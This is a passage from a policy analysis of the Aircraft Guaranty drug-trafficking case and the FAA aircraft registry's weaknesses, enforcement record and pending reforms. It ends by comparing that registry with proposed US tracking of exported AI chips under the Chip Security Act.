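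Police arrested Mercer-Erwin in 2020. In early 2021 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Texas, announced an unsealed indictment of eight people in *Eight Individuals Indicted for Transnational Drug Trafficking, Money Laundering, and Financial Crimes*. The defendants included Mercer-Erwin, her daughter Kayleigh Moffett, the Florida aircraft broker Federico Machado, and Carlos Villarrutia (also spelled Villaurrutia in court papers), a broker from McAllen, Texas. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to distribute cocaine, launder money, commit wire fraud, and break export and aircraft-registration laws. They put the alleged criminal activity at about $350 million since 2016. That figure covers more than drug trafficking, because the indictment also included a separate fraud on investors.

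Moffett and Villarrutia pleaded guilty in April 2023, and Moffett's deal gave her five years' probation. Mercer-Erwin went to trial that month in Sherman, Texas. After two weeks of evidence and a day and a half of deliberation, the jury convicted her on four counts on 4 May 2023 (Aviation Week, *Former NAFA Board Member Convicted Of Federal Drug Trafficking*). Two counts were for cocaine conspiracies, one of them involving cocaine bound for the United States, and the others were for money laundering and wire fraud. She was not convicted of breaking registration law, although the indictment had included that charge.

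On 20 November 2024 Judge Amos Mazzant sentenced her to 16 years in prison. Five years of supervised release will follow, according to AIN's *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Sentenced in Drug Scheme* (2024).

### What Mercer-Erwin knew

Mercer-Erwin told the jury that she had vetted aircraft owners thoroughly and had no part in drug smuggling. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored warnings that traffickers were using aircraft in her trusts.

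One piece of evidence concerned an AGC jet that landed in the Guatemalan jungle in early 2020 with nearly two tons of cocaine on board. Video of the jet spread widely within days. Machado messaged Mercer-Erwin that her plane had been "rescued from the landing strip", and she replied, "It's no longer registered." She did not report the seizure to the US government.

Her reply alone is ambiguous, because an innocent trustee who had already given up the registration might have written the same thing. The pattern of her other filings is more incriminating. According to the IRS, whenever police seized an AGC aircraft carrying drugs, she tried to distance herself from it by using fictitious information to transfer its ownership. WFAA reports that investigators accused Moffett of doing this too, and that the two women had some of the aircraft deregistered instead. Prosecutors also said that Mercer-Erwin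 had forged documents and given false locations for aircraft. Few, if any, of the seized or wrecked aircraft were where AGC had reported.

An FAA examiner would have had trouble spotting these late filings, because a transfer or deregistration looks routine unless somebody has reported the seizure in Guatemala to the registry. Anyone who then looks up the aircraft sees a new owner or a cancelled registration. But the older papers stay in the file, so an investigator who knows the date of the seizure can work out who held title at the time and how soon afterwards they filed to transfer or deregister the aircraft.

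The jury found that Mercer-Erwin knowingly took part in the conspiracy, but its verdict does not establish how much she knew about each aircraft. Over 1,000 aircraft appeared in her company's books, and prosecutors linked only some of them to drugs.

### The jet that Belize seized

A Gulfstream jet with the N-number N311BD changed hands three times on one day in December 2019. According to prosecutors, an aircraft museum sold it to a company linked to the Sinaloa cartel, which sold it to Heriberto Calderon Gastelum, who transferred it to AGC to register in trust. Six days later it flew to Mexico. On 27 February 2020, 73 days after the transfers, authorities in Belize seized it with 2,310 kilograms of cocaine, then the largest seizure in the country's history.

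Calderon was a convicted drug trafficker whom the United States had deported. Grassley and the prosecutors both point out that a Google search of his name would have revealed his criminal record.

Calderon may also have been buying the jet for somebody else. Investigators traced the Apple logo stamped on the cocaine bricks to the Sinaloa cartel, and the company that sold him the jet had links to the same cartel. FAA rules forbid anyone to register an aircraft as a nominee, meaning an owner acting on another person's behalf. But AGC registered the jet as trustee, which the rules allow, and its certificate would have looked the same whether the beneficiary was Calderon or the cartel. Neither Grassley nor WFAA says who paid for the jet, so the idea that Calderon bought it for someone else remains an inference.

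A trustee who had looked him up could have refused his business, but the FAA has less discretion. Its officials told government auditors that they cannot deny or revoke a registration solely because it is associated with a person under US sanctions. The police could still have used his name to decide which aircraft to watch.

Requiring renewal every three or seven years would not have helped either, because the jet went from a museum to a drug seizure in less than three months.

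### Owners whose transfers the FAA froze

After Mercer-Erwin's arrest, the Justice Department directed the FAA to suspend title transfers for more than four dozen aircraft held in trust (Wynbrandt, 2023, *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Guilty of Drug Trafficking*). The suspension raised doubts in the industry about the registrations of about 6,000 other aircraft held in trusts.

A freeze stops a suspect from selling an aircraft before the police can examine it, but it also restricts honest owners. If the French hotelier had chosen AGC as his trustee instead of a bank in Utah, and his jet had been on the list, he could not have sold it or moved it to another trustee. A buyer who had agreed to pay for the jet could not have completed the purchase. The hotelier would have been especially vulnerable because AGC, not he, would have held legal title.

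It is unclear how many of the frozen aircraft belonged to innocent people. An agent from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the federal agency that led the case, testified that he had checked AGC's aircraft for "derogatory" information, meaning information suggesting crime. He found such information on over 100 aircraft and had to follow up with in-person interviews. If he checked the whole fleet, he found nothing suspicious about roughly nine aircraft in ten. Most of AGC's clients may therefore have been ordinary owners who had to worry about the criminal case against their trustee.

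### The fake aircraft sales

The wire fraud conviction concerned a Ponzi scheme, in which the organisers repay earlier investors with money from later ones. Machado recruited investors to put down deposits on aircraft he was supposedly buying. The investors expected to earn large fees, and their agreements said the deposits were fully refundable. They sent the money to Mercer-Erwin's title company, which was supposed to hold it in escrow until the sale went through or the deposit was returned.

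None of the aircraft was for sale. Some had owners who knew nothing about the deals, and others were airliners no longer in service. Mercer-Erwin moved deposits out of escrow into accounts that her co-conspirators controlled. When each sale fell through, they found a new investor and used the new deposit to repay the previous investor. She collected an escrow fee of between $25,000 and $150,000 on each deal.

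WFAA reported that investors lost at least $240 million in as many as 100 fake deals. A secret ledger and bank records indicated that Mercer-Erwin made $4.9 million and Machado made $75 million. Mercer-Erwin denied taking part and said that Machado had deceived her. Machado told WFAA that the money had gone into his mining business in Guatemala and had nothing to do with drugs.

Machado's case ended differently from hers. He fought extradition from Argentina until November 2025 and pleaded guilty on 18 May 2026 to conspiring to launder money and commit wire fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Recommendation on Guilty Plea* (2026). Alconada Mon's *Fred Machado fue condenado a seis años de prisión en Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that he was sentenced to six years in prison on 10 November 2026. Prosecutors dropped the drug charge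 under the plea deal, so no court has convicted him of trafficking, though the dismissal is not a finding of innocence, according to Diario Panorama's *Condenaron a Fred Machado a seis años de prisión en Estados Unidos*.

The fraud caused enormous losses, but it is weak evidence about the registry. A registry shows who owns an aircraft, not whether the owner wants to sell it, so the scheme would have worked even if the record had been perfectly accurate. An investor could have exposed a deal by finding the registered owner and calling to ask whether the aircraft was for sale.

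### Carlos Villarrutia's shell companies

Unlike AGC, which used trusts, Villarrutia mainly used companies. Grassley reports that Villarrutia created more than twelve shell companies and registered aircraft to them, and that eight of those aircraft were later involved in "narcotic events". An HSI agent gave the count of eight in testimony at a January 2021 hearing on whether to keep Villarrutia in custody.

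Investigators connected him to his uncle, Christian Esquino Nuñez, known as Ed, a Mexican national with US convictions for falsifying aircraft logbooks and distributing cocaine. Nuñez had already attracted attention in December 2012, when the singer Jenni Rivera died in Mexico in the crash of a jet registered to Starwood Management, a charter company. Nuñez had signed FAA documents as Starwood's manager, though his ownership ties to the company were unclear. The DEA seized two other Starwood aircraft in 2012.

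HSI began investigating Villarrutia about five years after the crash. The bank account of one of his companies, Ford Electric, showed several aircraft purchases and a $250,000 cheque to Nuñez. In April 2020 the DEA identified another of his companies, TWA International, as a supplier of aircraft that later turned up carrying drugs in Central and South America.

In a telephone interview that month, according to a DEA agent's affidavit, Nuñez said that the Jalisco New Generation cartel had paid him in cash for aircraft that it used to transport drugs. A money launderer in Mexico City moved the cash into TWA International's accounts in the United States, and Nuñez used most of it to buy more aircraft for cartel members. The affidavit is an investigator's account of a phone call, so it deserves less weight than testimony that defence lawyers could challenge at trial, but the bank records support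 part of it.

These aircraft were registered to American companies, as the rules require, and an examiner reviewing one application would have had little reason to connect it with the others. A single identifier for each person across applications might have linked the dozen companies if Villarrutia's name appeared in their papers, but it would have worked less well if he had named other people as managers.

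### Why traffickers wanted an N-number

An HSI agent testified that US-registered aircraft attract less scrutiny abroad because they carry the sovereignty of the United States, and that foreign militaries are less likely to shoot them down. Joe Gutheinz, a lawyer and former FAA investigator, told WFAA that foreign officials tend to assume the Americans have approved whatever the aircraft is doing.

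The drug pilot who testified at Mercer-Erwin's trial said that registering an aircraft in the United States helped owners evade Mexican taxes, and that the paperwork took much less time than in Mexico. He added that people who planned to use an aircraft illegally looked for trustees that asked for few documents and did little vetting, because "they are going to have that plane disappear".

His testimony is useful because he could describe what buyers wanted, which registry files do not record. It also suggests that strict trustees lose suspicious customers to lax ones. If so, criminal aircraft would cluster among the least careful trustees, and we could not infer much about the rest of the industry from a careful bank's low rate of trouble. However, he was only one witness, and an honest Mexican owner might also want faster paperwork.

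An N-number did not always protect an aircraft from attack. In 2020 the Venezuelan military shot down an AGC aircraft that federal investigators had linked to drugs. An N-number also helped little in the air once the pilot had switched off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to air traffic controllers. Jesus Daniel Romero, who led a US task force in Guatemala that tracked drug flights, told WFAA that pilots often did this on the way to collect cocaine. The N-number was probably most useful before the flight, while the aircraft sat at an airport in Mexico where officials could see it.

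### Aircraft bought for a single flight

Traffickers often bought jets that were near the end of their working lives and expected to lose them. An HSI agent called them "one-time-use aircraft" and said that buyers paid from about $350,000 to $900,000. The aircraft flew from the United States to Mexico and usually stayed there for one to six months, though some stayed a year or longer. They then flew to Venezuela, picked up between 200 kilograms and two tons of cocaine, and carried it to Central America, where traffickers unloaded it for the journey north.

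The agent put the wholesale price of cocaine in Dallas at roughly $25,000 a kilogram. The table compares the value of loads at that price with the price of a $900,000 aircraft, the top of the agent's range for aircraft prices.

| Load | Value in Dallas at $25,000 a kilogram | Cost of the aircraft as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg, the smallest load in the testimony | $5 million | 18% |
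| 2,000 kg | $50 million | 1.8% |
| 2,310 kg, the load seized in Belize | $57.8 million | 1.6% |

Grassley values the smallest load at up to $20 million, based on a street price of $100 a gram. That figure is less useful for understanding the cartel's decision, because local dealers keep some of the street price. Even the wholesale figure overstates the profit, because the cartel also has to buy the cocaine, pay the crew and get the load from Central America to Texas, and it sometimes loses the load. But a 200-kilogram flight that succeeds would still make money after the loss of a $900,000 aircraft, unless those other costs came to $4.1 million or more.

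This explains why losing aircraft did not deter traffickers. Crews often burned or buried the jets after unloading, which made their ownership harder to trace. Romero told the station that nobody had ever asked for the return of the jet found in the Guatemalan jungle.

The usual penalties in aircraft registration work badly against such buyers. Cancelling a certificate punishes an owner who wants to keep flying, but it matters little to a trafficker who has already burned the aircraft. Losing a jet also hurts a cartel far less than losing the cocaine. Trustees and brokers are easier to deter because they want to keep their businesses and can be sent to prison. David Hernandez, an aviation finance lawyer, told WFAA after the verdict that trust companies were terrified of being held responsible for their clients' actions. He expected them to investigate clients much more carefully.

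### How common such cases are

Nobody knows what share of US-registered aircraft carry drugs. Cases come to light when soldiers find an aircraft, an informant talks or an investigator follows a payment, so they leave out undetected flights. The Guatemalan army's director of intelligence testified that the military had identified about 500 illegal airstrips in the country. At one of them, an officer with ten soldiers came under fire from about 150 people while trying to reach a US-registered aircraft. The attackers had already blocked one road and thrown spikes across another, which gave the crew time to unload and the pilots time to escape. Some flights that the authorities knew about must have left little evidence of who owned the aircraft.

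Even for AGC, the scale of the problem looks very different depending on which aircraft are counted. WFAA found court records that linked four AGC aircraft to drugs in 2020: two that authorities seized with drugs on board, one that burned on an airstrip in Venezuela, and the one that the Venezuelan military shot down. Those four were less than 0.5 per cent of the company's fleet. The HSI agent's check, however, produced suspicious information about more than 100 aircraft, or up to a tenth of the fleet.

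The true share could lie outside that range. The four cases are only the known ones from a single year, and traffickers had reasons to destroy the evidence. The larger figure includes aircraft that needed further investigation, and some of their owners may have had innocent explanations. The agent may also have missed traffickers who had no criminal record.

AGC's rate would also be a poor estimate for trusts in general, because prosecutors had good reasons to investigate that company. The government later reviewed dozens of other trust companies, according to WFAA. The share of suspicious aircraft at those companies would be more informative, especially if investigators chose some of the companies at random.

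### Whether the indictment reduced drug flights

Several witnesses at the trial said that drug flights fell after the indictment. Romero testified that air activity in Guatemala had been rising since he arrived in 2017 and had peaked at more than 120 aircraft. He said the number fell after the indictment became public, especially among US-registered jets, and that the change was obvious within 90 to 120 days. He told WFAA that his task force sometimes went 30 to 90 days without seeing an aircraft.

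Colombian figures also show a fall in drug flights. According to WFAA, Lieutenant Colonel Alex Humberto Landino of the Colombian Air Force testified that the number of jets carrying drugs in the Caribbean fell by 59 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Grassley cites trial testimony from a Colombian Air Force colonel that "narcotics air events" fell by 64.84 per cent. The two figures may cover different types of aircraft or different periods.

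The timing is suggestive, and Romero's remark about US-registered jets is the strongest evidence. If the indictment made it harder for traffickers to get American registration, those jets should have disappeared first, whereas a general decline in smuggling would presumably have affected aircraft from every country.

But other things changed too. The Colombian officer partly credited better cooperation between countries, and the pandemic disrupted travel and trade during the same period. Flights may also have fallen partly because they had been unusually high just before the indictment. Traffickers could have moved cocaine by sea instead, or become better at avoiding detection. Landino testified that cocaine seizures in Central America fell by 29 per cent, about half as much as the number of jets did. This is consistent with some of the trade moving to other transport, though seizures also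 depend on how hard the authorities look.

The evidence does not establish Grassley's claim that the fall demonstrates how valuable US registration was to traffickers, because the indictment named both a trustee who registered aircraft and a broker who supplied them. Flights could have fallen because traffickers lost access to N-numbers, because they lost a source of cheap jets, or because other brokers and trustees became frightened. Separating these explanations would require monthly counts of drug flights by country of registration and the dates when each supplier stopped doing business.

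## What happened when the FAA enforced its rules and tried to reform them

Federal prosecutors took about four years to investigate and convict the owner of Aircraft Guaranty. The FAA can act faster because it can revoke or suspend a registration by administrative order, which makes the aircraft illegal to fly. It has seldom done so. GAO counted 51 revocations and one suspension between 2010 and 2018. One company received more than 40 of these penalties because it was not a valid corporation under state law, and all other owners together received fewer than a dozen.

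The number is low partly because the FAA seeks compliance before punishment. It tells an owner about a suspected violation and allows time to respond, and most owners then fix the problem. This is reasonable when an owner forgot to file a form, but it also lets people who lied on an application escape a penalty. FAA agents who assist the police described an international operation in which owners facing enforcement moved their aircraft into noncitizen trusts. The registrations then complied with the rules, and nobody pursued the original false statements.

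Inspections abroad suggest that violations are much more common than revocations. In 2016 and 2017, DEA and FAA officials examined US-registered aircraft in Guatemala at the government's request. They inspected 81 aircraft and found more than 25 registration violations, some by US corporations whose presidents did not meet the citizenship test. That is about half the number of violations the FAA had punished with revocation in nine years. Authorities also seized eight aircraft, worth about $2.5 million, and over 400 kilograms of cocaine. Guatemala lies on a major drug route, so the violation rate there can't be applied to the whole registry.

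### Sanctions and seizures

The FAA says it cannot refuse or revoke a registration over sanctions alone, so it flags the record to let the Treasury ask for a delay or alert the police. FAA officials told GAO that checking every applicant against the sanctions lists would need more resources and slow registration. GAO answered that the new computer system could run these checks automatically.

One case shows how little the flags achieved. In 2017 the Treasury sanctioned a senior Venezuelan official over drug trafficking and blocked a US company's aircraft. According to the Treasury, the official's front man owned or controlled the company. The FAA removed the aircraft from the registry in 2019, but only because the renewal papers contained numerous errors. It had also issued the blocked company a dealer's certificate, because its flags did not cover dealers' records. The company kept the certificate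 until it expired a year later. GAO found that the FAA had no mechanism for suspending or revoking such certificates.

Other agencies can seize the aircraft itself. Homeland Security data list 163 aircraft seized in fiscal years 2010 to 2018. The government returned about 30 per cent to their owners and sold another 30 per cent. Justice Department data list 139 aircraft whose owners forfeited them or paid cash instead. The two totals may overlap, because agencies sometimes hand aircraft to each other. They also cover cases involving drug trafficking and other crimes, so they don't show how many aircraft the government seized for registration offences.

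That number is probably small. Prosecutors must prove that an owner broke the registration law knowingly and wilfully, and Justice Department officials said that a seized aircraft usually goes back to its owner in a plea deal. Storing the aircraft is also expensive. In 2018 the FAA and the Justice Department began work on a warning letter for repeat offenders, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know the rules.

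### Southern Aircraft Consultancy

On 13 January 2026 the FAA used its power over registration on a far larger scale, telling Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc. (SACI), a trustee based in Norfolk, England, that all its registration certificates were invalid. According to FAA (2026), the company had violated US citizenship requirements when it submitted its applications. SACI had 21 days to surrender the certificates, but the aircraft were grounded immediately.

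The decision covered 803 registrations and grounded more than 700 aircraft, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *FAA grounds 700-plus aircraft ruling registrations invalid*. Other reports put the grounded fleet at about 800, and AIN's *FAA Aircraft Grounding Places Spotlight on Trust Selection* (2026) later put it at nearly 650. The figures may differ partly because some of the registered aircraft could no longer fly. *FAA Grounds 800 Aircraft Due to Invalid Registrations under Trustee SACI* (Trautvetter, 2026) reported that only 52 were turboprops, business jets or turbine helicopters. One of the others was a Cessna 182 belonging to the British magazine FLYER, according to its article *Grounded! N-registered aircraft held in trust with Southern Aircraft Consultancy*.

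In one day, the FAA invalidated more than fifteen times as many registrations as it had revoked between 2010 and 2018, without having to find or seize any aircraft. The British regulator took steps to enforce the grounding in the UK, according to AOPA UK's *Grounding of US (N) Registered Aircraft held in trust* (2026). Owners also had financial reasons to obey, because flying without a valid registration could void their insurance and losing registration could put them in default on an aircraft loan. Pilots risk their licences too. In *Hardwick v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Higginbotham (2026) described a professional pilot whom the FAA suspended for 150 days for twice flying an aircraft whose tail number did not match its papers.

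The grounding affected people whom nobody had accused of anything, as did the freeze on title transfers at Aircraft Guaranty. If the French hotelier had chosen SACI as his trustee, he could not have flown his jet home from the workshop in Malta, even with perfect maintenance and honest paperwork of his own.

Applicants could fly within the United States while they waited, but this did not help owners in Europe. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Orders Surrender of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy* (2026) warned that aircraft outside US airspace could not operate until the FAA had confirmed the new registration. Their owners could ask for faster processing by declaring an international flight.

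The law gave the FAA some reason to act so abruptly. Scott McCreary, an aviation lawyer in Oklahoma, told Corporate Jet Investor that there is no grace period when a registered owner fails the citizenship test. The safety case for an immediate grounding was weaker. AOPA UK pointed out that the FAA's action concerned eligibility, not airworthiness, and SACI had been acting as a trustee for more than 20 years. Giving owners a few weeks to find another trustee would probably have added little danger, though the FAA would have had to tolerate flights under certificates it considered invalid.

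SACI told its clients the decision was a complete shock. It said it met the citizenship rules as far as it knew, based on legal advice, and would challenge the FAA. Within two days it had agreed to sell itself to Valiair, a trust company in Wyoming. Valiair bought SACI's shares, which avoided transferring the title to every aircraft, but each one still needed a new registration application, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Valiair to acquire Southern Aircraft Consultancy following FAA action*.

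The FAA began processing temporary certificates on 23 January, ten days after the grounding, for owners who had returned the old certificates and filed new papers. *FAA Issuing New Registrations for Grounded SACI Aircraft* (Lynch, 2026) reported that a lawyer at the firm handling the applications expected to finish within a few weeks. The quick recovery suggests that most of these aircraft had a legitimate owner who could produce the right documents.

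### Why nobody caught the problem earlier

The FAA's notice did not explain how SACI had failed the citizenship test. SACI thought the FAA objected to its use of staff in the UK to administer the trusts. Jack Gilchrist, whose law firm worked for SACI and Valiair on the new registrations, told AIN instead that SACI had once clearly qualified, but that its ownership had since passed through a family by inheritance. Both explanations could be right, because the test covers both who holds the votes and who actually controls the company.

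If Gilchrist is right, there may have been no error that the examiners could see. A trustee company establishes its citizenship by filing an affidavit. Suppose an American who owns 60 per cent of such a company dies and leaves the shares to a British son. Americans no longer hold 75 per cent of the company's votes, but its name, address and signature look the same on the next application. Renewal wouldn't necessarily reveal the change either.

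The FAA had a reason to look at SACI much earlier. In January 2019 a Piper Malibu crashed into the sea near Guernsey, killing the footballer Emiliano Sala and the pilot. The British accident investigators' *Report on the accident to Piper PA-46-310P Malibu, N264DB* (AAIB, 2020) named SACI as the registered owner. The trustee's citizenship had no evident connection with the crash, but David Hernandez, the aviation lawyer and former FAA prosecutor who commented on the Aircraft Guaranty verdict, asked why the agency had taken nearly seven years to act.

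Lawyers told AIN that the case appeared to be a one-off and that they had seen no wider campaign against trustees. NBAA (2026) advised owners to investigate a trustee before hiring it, and McCreary added that they should keep monitoring it afterwards. To follow this sensible advice, a foreign owner would have to notice a defect that the FAA itself apparently missed for years.

The agency had already taken sweeping action against trusts in 2010, when it stopped processing registrations that relied on noncitizen trusts and NBAA warned of "catastrophic consequences", according to AIN's *FAA Policy Change on Owner Trusts Prompts Pushback* (2010). An agency that checks little at the start has fewer chances to correct one trustee's problem while it is still small.

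### Progress on GAO's recommendations

In 2020, GAO made 15 recommendations that would have given the FAA more of those chances. By December 2025, the FAA had implemented four and partly addressed one, according to GAO's updates.

| What GAO recommended | Number of recommendations | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of fraud and plan a response | 3 | Implemented |
| Store ownership papers in a form that computers can analyse | 1 | Implemented |
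| Give police the declarations of international operations | 1 | Partly addressed |
| Collect more details about individual and beneficial owners | 2 | Open; the FAA was considering a rule |
| Verify applicants and dealers | 1 | Open; the same rule would help |
| Raise fees to cover costs | 1 | Open; the FAA was considering a rule |
| Link people's records with a common identifier | 1 | Open; GAO was waiting for evidence |
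| Check sanctions lists, look for patterns of fraud and act on them | 3 | Open; partly dependent on an agreement with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) |
| Create a way to suspend or revoke dealers' certificates | 1 | Open |
| Make cooperation with law enforcement formal | 1 | Open; FAA lawyers were reviewing agreements |

Three of the four finished items were assessments or plans. They did not change what an applicant had to prove, though they may have been necessary first steps.

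The partly finished item has probably helped investigators more. In 2020, ordinary registration took 16 to 20 working days, but an owner who declared an international flight could get a certificate the same day or the next. The FAA did not pass these declarations to HSI. HSI officials told GAO that they might have seized one aircraft two years earlier if they had received the declaration. By June 2025 the FAA was sending HSI the declarations daily, which gives investigators a chance to examine a newly bought jet before it leaves the country.

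In May 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to carry out the recommendations. McCreary writes in *FAA implements new privacy protections for aircraft owners* that the agency had 180 days to complete four of them, including one to verify applicants. That deadline passed in November 2024, and more than a year later none of the four was complete.

### Verifying applicants

In March 2021 the FAA told GAO that it did not need a new rule to collect more personal details from individuals. Two years later it expected to start writing one by December 2023. Staff did not send a proposal to the agency's rulemaking office until November 2024.

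The FAA has used an outside service to check some applicants through CARES, its online registration system. But the FAA told GAO in 2023 that the system permanently saves only an individual's name, physical address and statement of citizenship.

CARES also began with the simpler kinds of owner. After the digital-filing rules came out in 2025, the law firm Shackelford noted that the system served individuals, corporations and LLCs but not yet noncitizen trusts. The online check therefore did not cover the applications in which a foreign owner is hardest to identify.

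Verifying applicants once would not have prevented the SACI problem if the company's ownership changed after it qualified. The FAA would also have to repeat the check, perhaps every year for a trustee with hundreds of aircraft. That would take much less work than re-registering the whole fleet.

### Linking owners with a common identifier

If Maria Lopez owns one aircraft directly, manages an LLC that owns a second and is the beneficiary of a trust that holds a third, a common identifier would put the same number on all three files. An investigator who found one aircraft could then find the others.

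The FAA told GAO in 2024 that CARES could use such an identifier for 88 per cent of its aircraft applicants. Individuals, corporations and LLCs made up exactly 88 per cent of registrations in GAO's 2018 breakdown, so the figure is probably the share of applicants whose type the system could handle. It is little help in estimating how many hidden owners the FAA had linked to their aircraft, because a bank acting as trustee is a corporation and could have its own identifier even though the foreigner behind the trust had none.

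The identifier also depends on the FAA verifying who applicants are, since someone who applies under two names may otherwise receive two numbers. If the FAA finished the identifier before the identity checks, the identifier would help investigators link registrations by honest or careless owners more than those by determined liars.

The FAA has said it will supply evidence of the links once CARES becomes the official system of record. It first told GAO to expect the changeover in late 2025, then revised that to early 2026. The FAA's privacy assessment, *Civil Aviation Registration Electronic Services (CARES)*, puts full operation in autumn 2026, five years after Congress's deadline.

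### The $5 fee

When the FAA extended the registration term to seven years, it left the fee at its 1964 level of $5, so owners now pay about 71 cents a year.

The FAA would have to charge about $66 per payment to cover the $4.6 million annual cost of its paperwork, assuming the number of payments stayed the same. Serious identity checks would raise the fee further. GAO argues that taxpayers have subsidised the owners of valuable assets for decades, and that the low fee limits the money available for verification.

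A higher fee could discourage some people from filing, especially owners of old aircraft that sit in barns. It would probably have little effect on anyone who flies, because $66 every seven years is trivial compared with the cost of fuel and insurance. The FAA could also keep address changes free.

By February 2024 the FAA had built a cost model for setting fees that would recover all its costs and keep up with inflation. It then planned to ask for public comment on new fees for aircraft registration and pilots' certificates. In December 2025 it was still considering the fee rule. Congress may have put less pressure on the agency over fees, since the deadlines McCreary lists from the 2024 Act don't include one for the fee recommendation.

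### Hiding owners' names from the public

The Act also ordered the FAA to publish less about aircraft owners, even though it required the agency to learn more about them. Section 803 gave the FAA two years to set up a process for withholding private owners' details, and the agency did so in about ten months. The section also lets owners ask the FAA to keep an aircraft's number out of widely shared data on noncommercial flights. Owners with a specific safety or security need can apply for a new identification code for the aircraft.

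These aims are compatible in principle, but the privacy request was easier to meet because hiding an existing name takes less work than verifying a new one. So far, outsiders can see less, and the FAA still lacks many of the checks that GAO recommended.

The FAA is considering withholding owners' details by default. In a July 2026 letter, AOPA and its allies asked the agency to disclose these details only where the registry's purposes require it, while preserving access for government and operational needs (Ryan 2026, *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data*). AOPA's Jim Coon objected in particular to using the data to collect airport fees.

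The owners' safety argument is good, because a stalker with an owner's home address and live flight tracking can learn when the owner is away. Wealthy owners can already hide their identities by registering through a trust or an LLC. Section 803 offers similar privacy to people who registered small planes in their own names and could not justify paying a lawyer to conceal their ownership.

Buyers and lenders have a competing interest in seeing owners' names. McCreary asks how they will trace title if a name is missing, and how quickly an owner can lift the restriction before a sale. In 1983 the Supreme Court described the registry as a central clearing house where anyone could find the claims on an aircraft. Giving approved title searchers access to the withheld names could solve much of the problem, but it would not help journalists.

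Reporters at WFAA and the Boston Globe found problems that the registry's own checks had missed. In *Flying High* (2021), Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from public information, examined suspected drug planes in Venezuela and asked why they had American registrations. Public data also helped honest owners in the SACI case. AOPA UK searched the registry, found 801 aircraft under the trustee's name and advised owners to check whether theirs was among them.

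The FAA could protect most private owners without losing this kind of scrutiny. It could hide an individual's name and home address but publish an owner number, so anyone could see how many aircraft had the same owner. Professional trustees have a much weaker claim to privacy, because they hold aircraft as a business and clients need to be able to investigate them. According to McCreary, the FAA has yet to say whether a trustee may ask it to withhold their details.

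## How AI accelerators differ from aircraft as things to register

The United States has no registry of who owns AI accelerators. A company in Texas can sell a server full of them to a company in Ohio without telling any federal agency. By contrast, the seller of a 50-year-old Cessna has 21 days to notify the FAA. The federal government mostly starts recording chips when they are exported. The bills before Congress in December 2026 would add to those export records but would not create a general list of owners.

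### What US law records now, and what Congress may add

Exporters of advanced AI chips must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The controls also cover sending chips from one foreign country to another or transferring them within one. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), applicants have no presumption of approval. Each application gives the government a record of where the chips are supposed to go and who is supposed to use them. If the chips later go elsewhere and nobody reports it, that record becomes as misleading as an aircraft registration that still names the seller after a sale.

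The Chip Security Act is meant to detect such diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act was still not law at that point, and its wording could change.

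The June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the approved site, a periodic statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, or a ping-based location check, in which a chip exchanges signals with a computer at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near that computer.

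Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current end-user of each of these chips. It could require the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or exports them. The text would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip but would not require the record to name the owner. The FAA, by contrast, records who holds title to an aircraft but not where it is or who operates it.

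The two systems also cover opposite sides of the border. The FAA removes an aircraft from its registry on export, and another country's registry normally takes over. Huizenga's text covers chips abroad and does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, so a developer could install 100,000 accelerators in an Arizona data centre without any of them having to appear in the record.

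Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have weakened the duty to report diversion. The original 2025 text, published by the House Select Committee on China, required Commerce to make licence holders report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The committee's March 2026 version still required a reporting rule, but for cases where a security mechanism could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include such a rule. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objected that the record of locations and end-users is optional, and that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

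The other bills would record less. The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which senators also want in the defence bill, aim to limit China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations but would not create a registry. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That would involve some record of licensed chips, but Foster has not published a text.

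Congress would pay for little checking under the March version of the Chip Security Act. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would require ten more employees at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031, or a little over $2 million a year. That is about half of what the FAA spends on aircraft registration paperwork.

### Earlier proposals for an ownership ledger

Researchers had more ambitious plans before Congress took up the subject. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a PhD researcher at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking how developers train large models. The directory would help inspectors find the chips. According to Asterisk, the chips would occasionally save snapshots of their computations, and inspectors would compare these with the training runs the developer had declared.

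Asterisk argued that tracking physical objects is not technically difficult when very few companies make them, but that it requires coordination and incentives. The FAA's experience supports the second point, since its records became inaccurate mainly because owners did not report changes.

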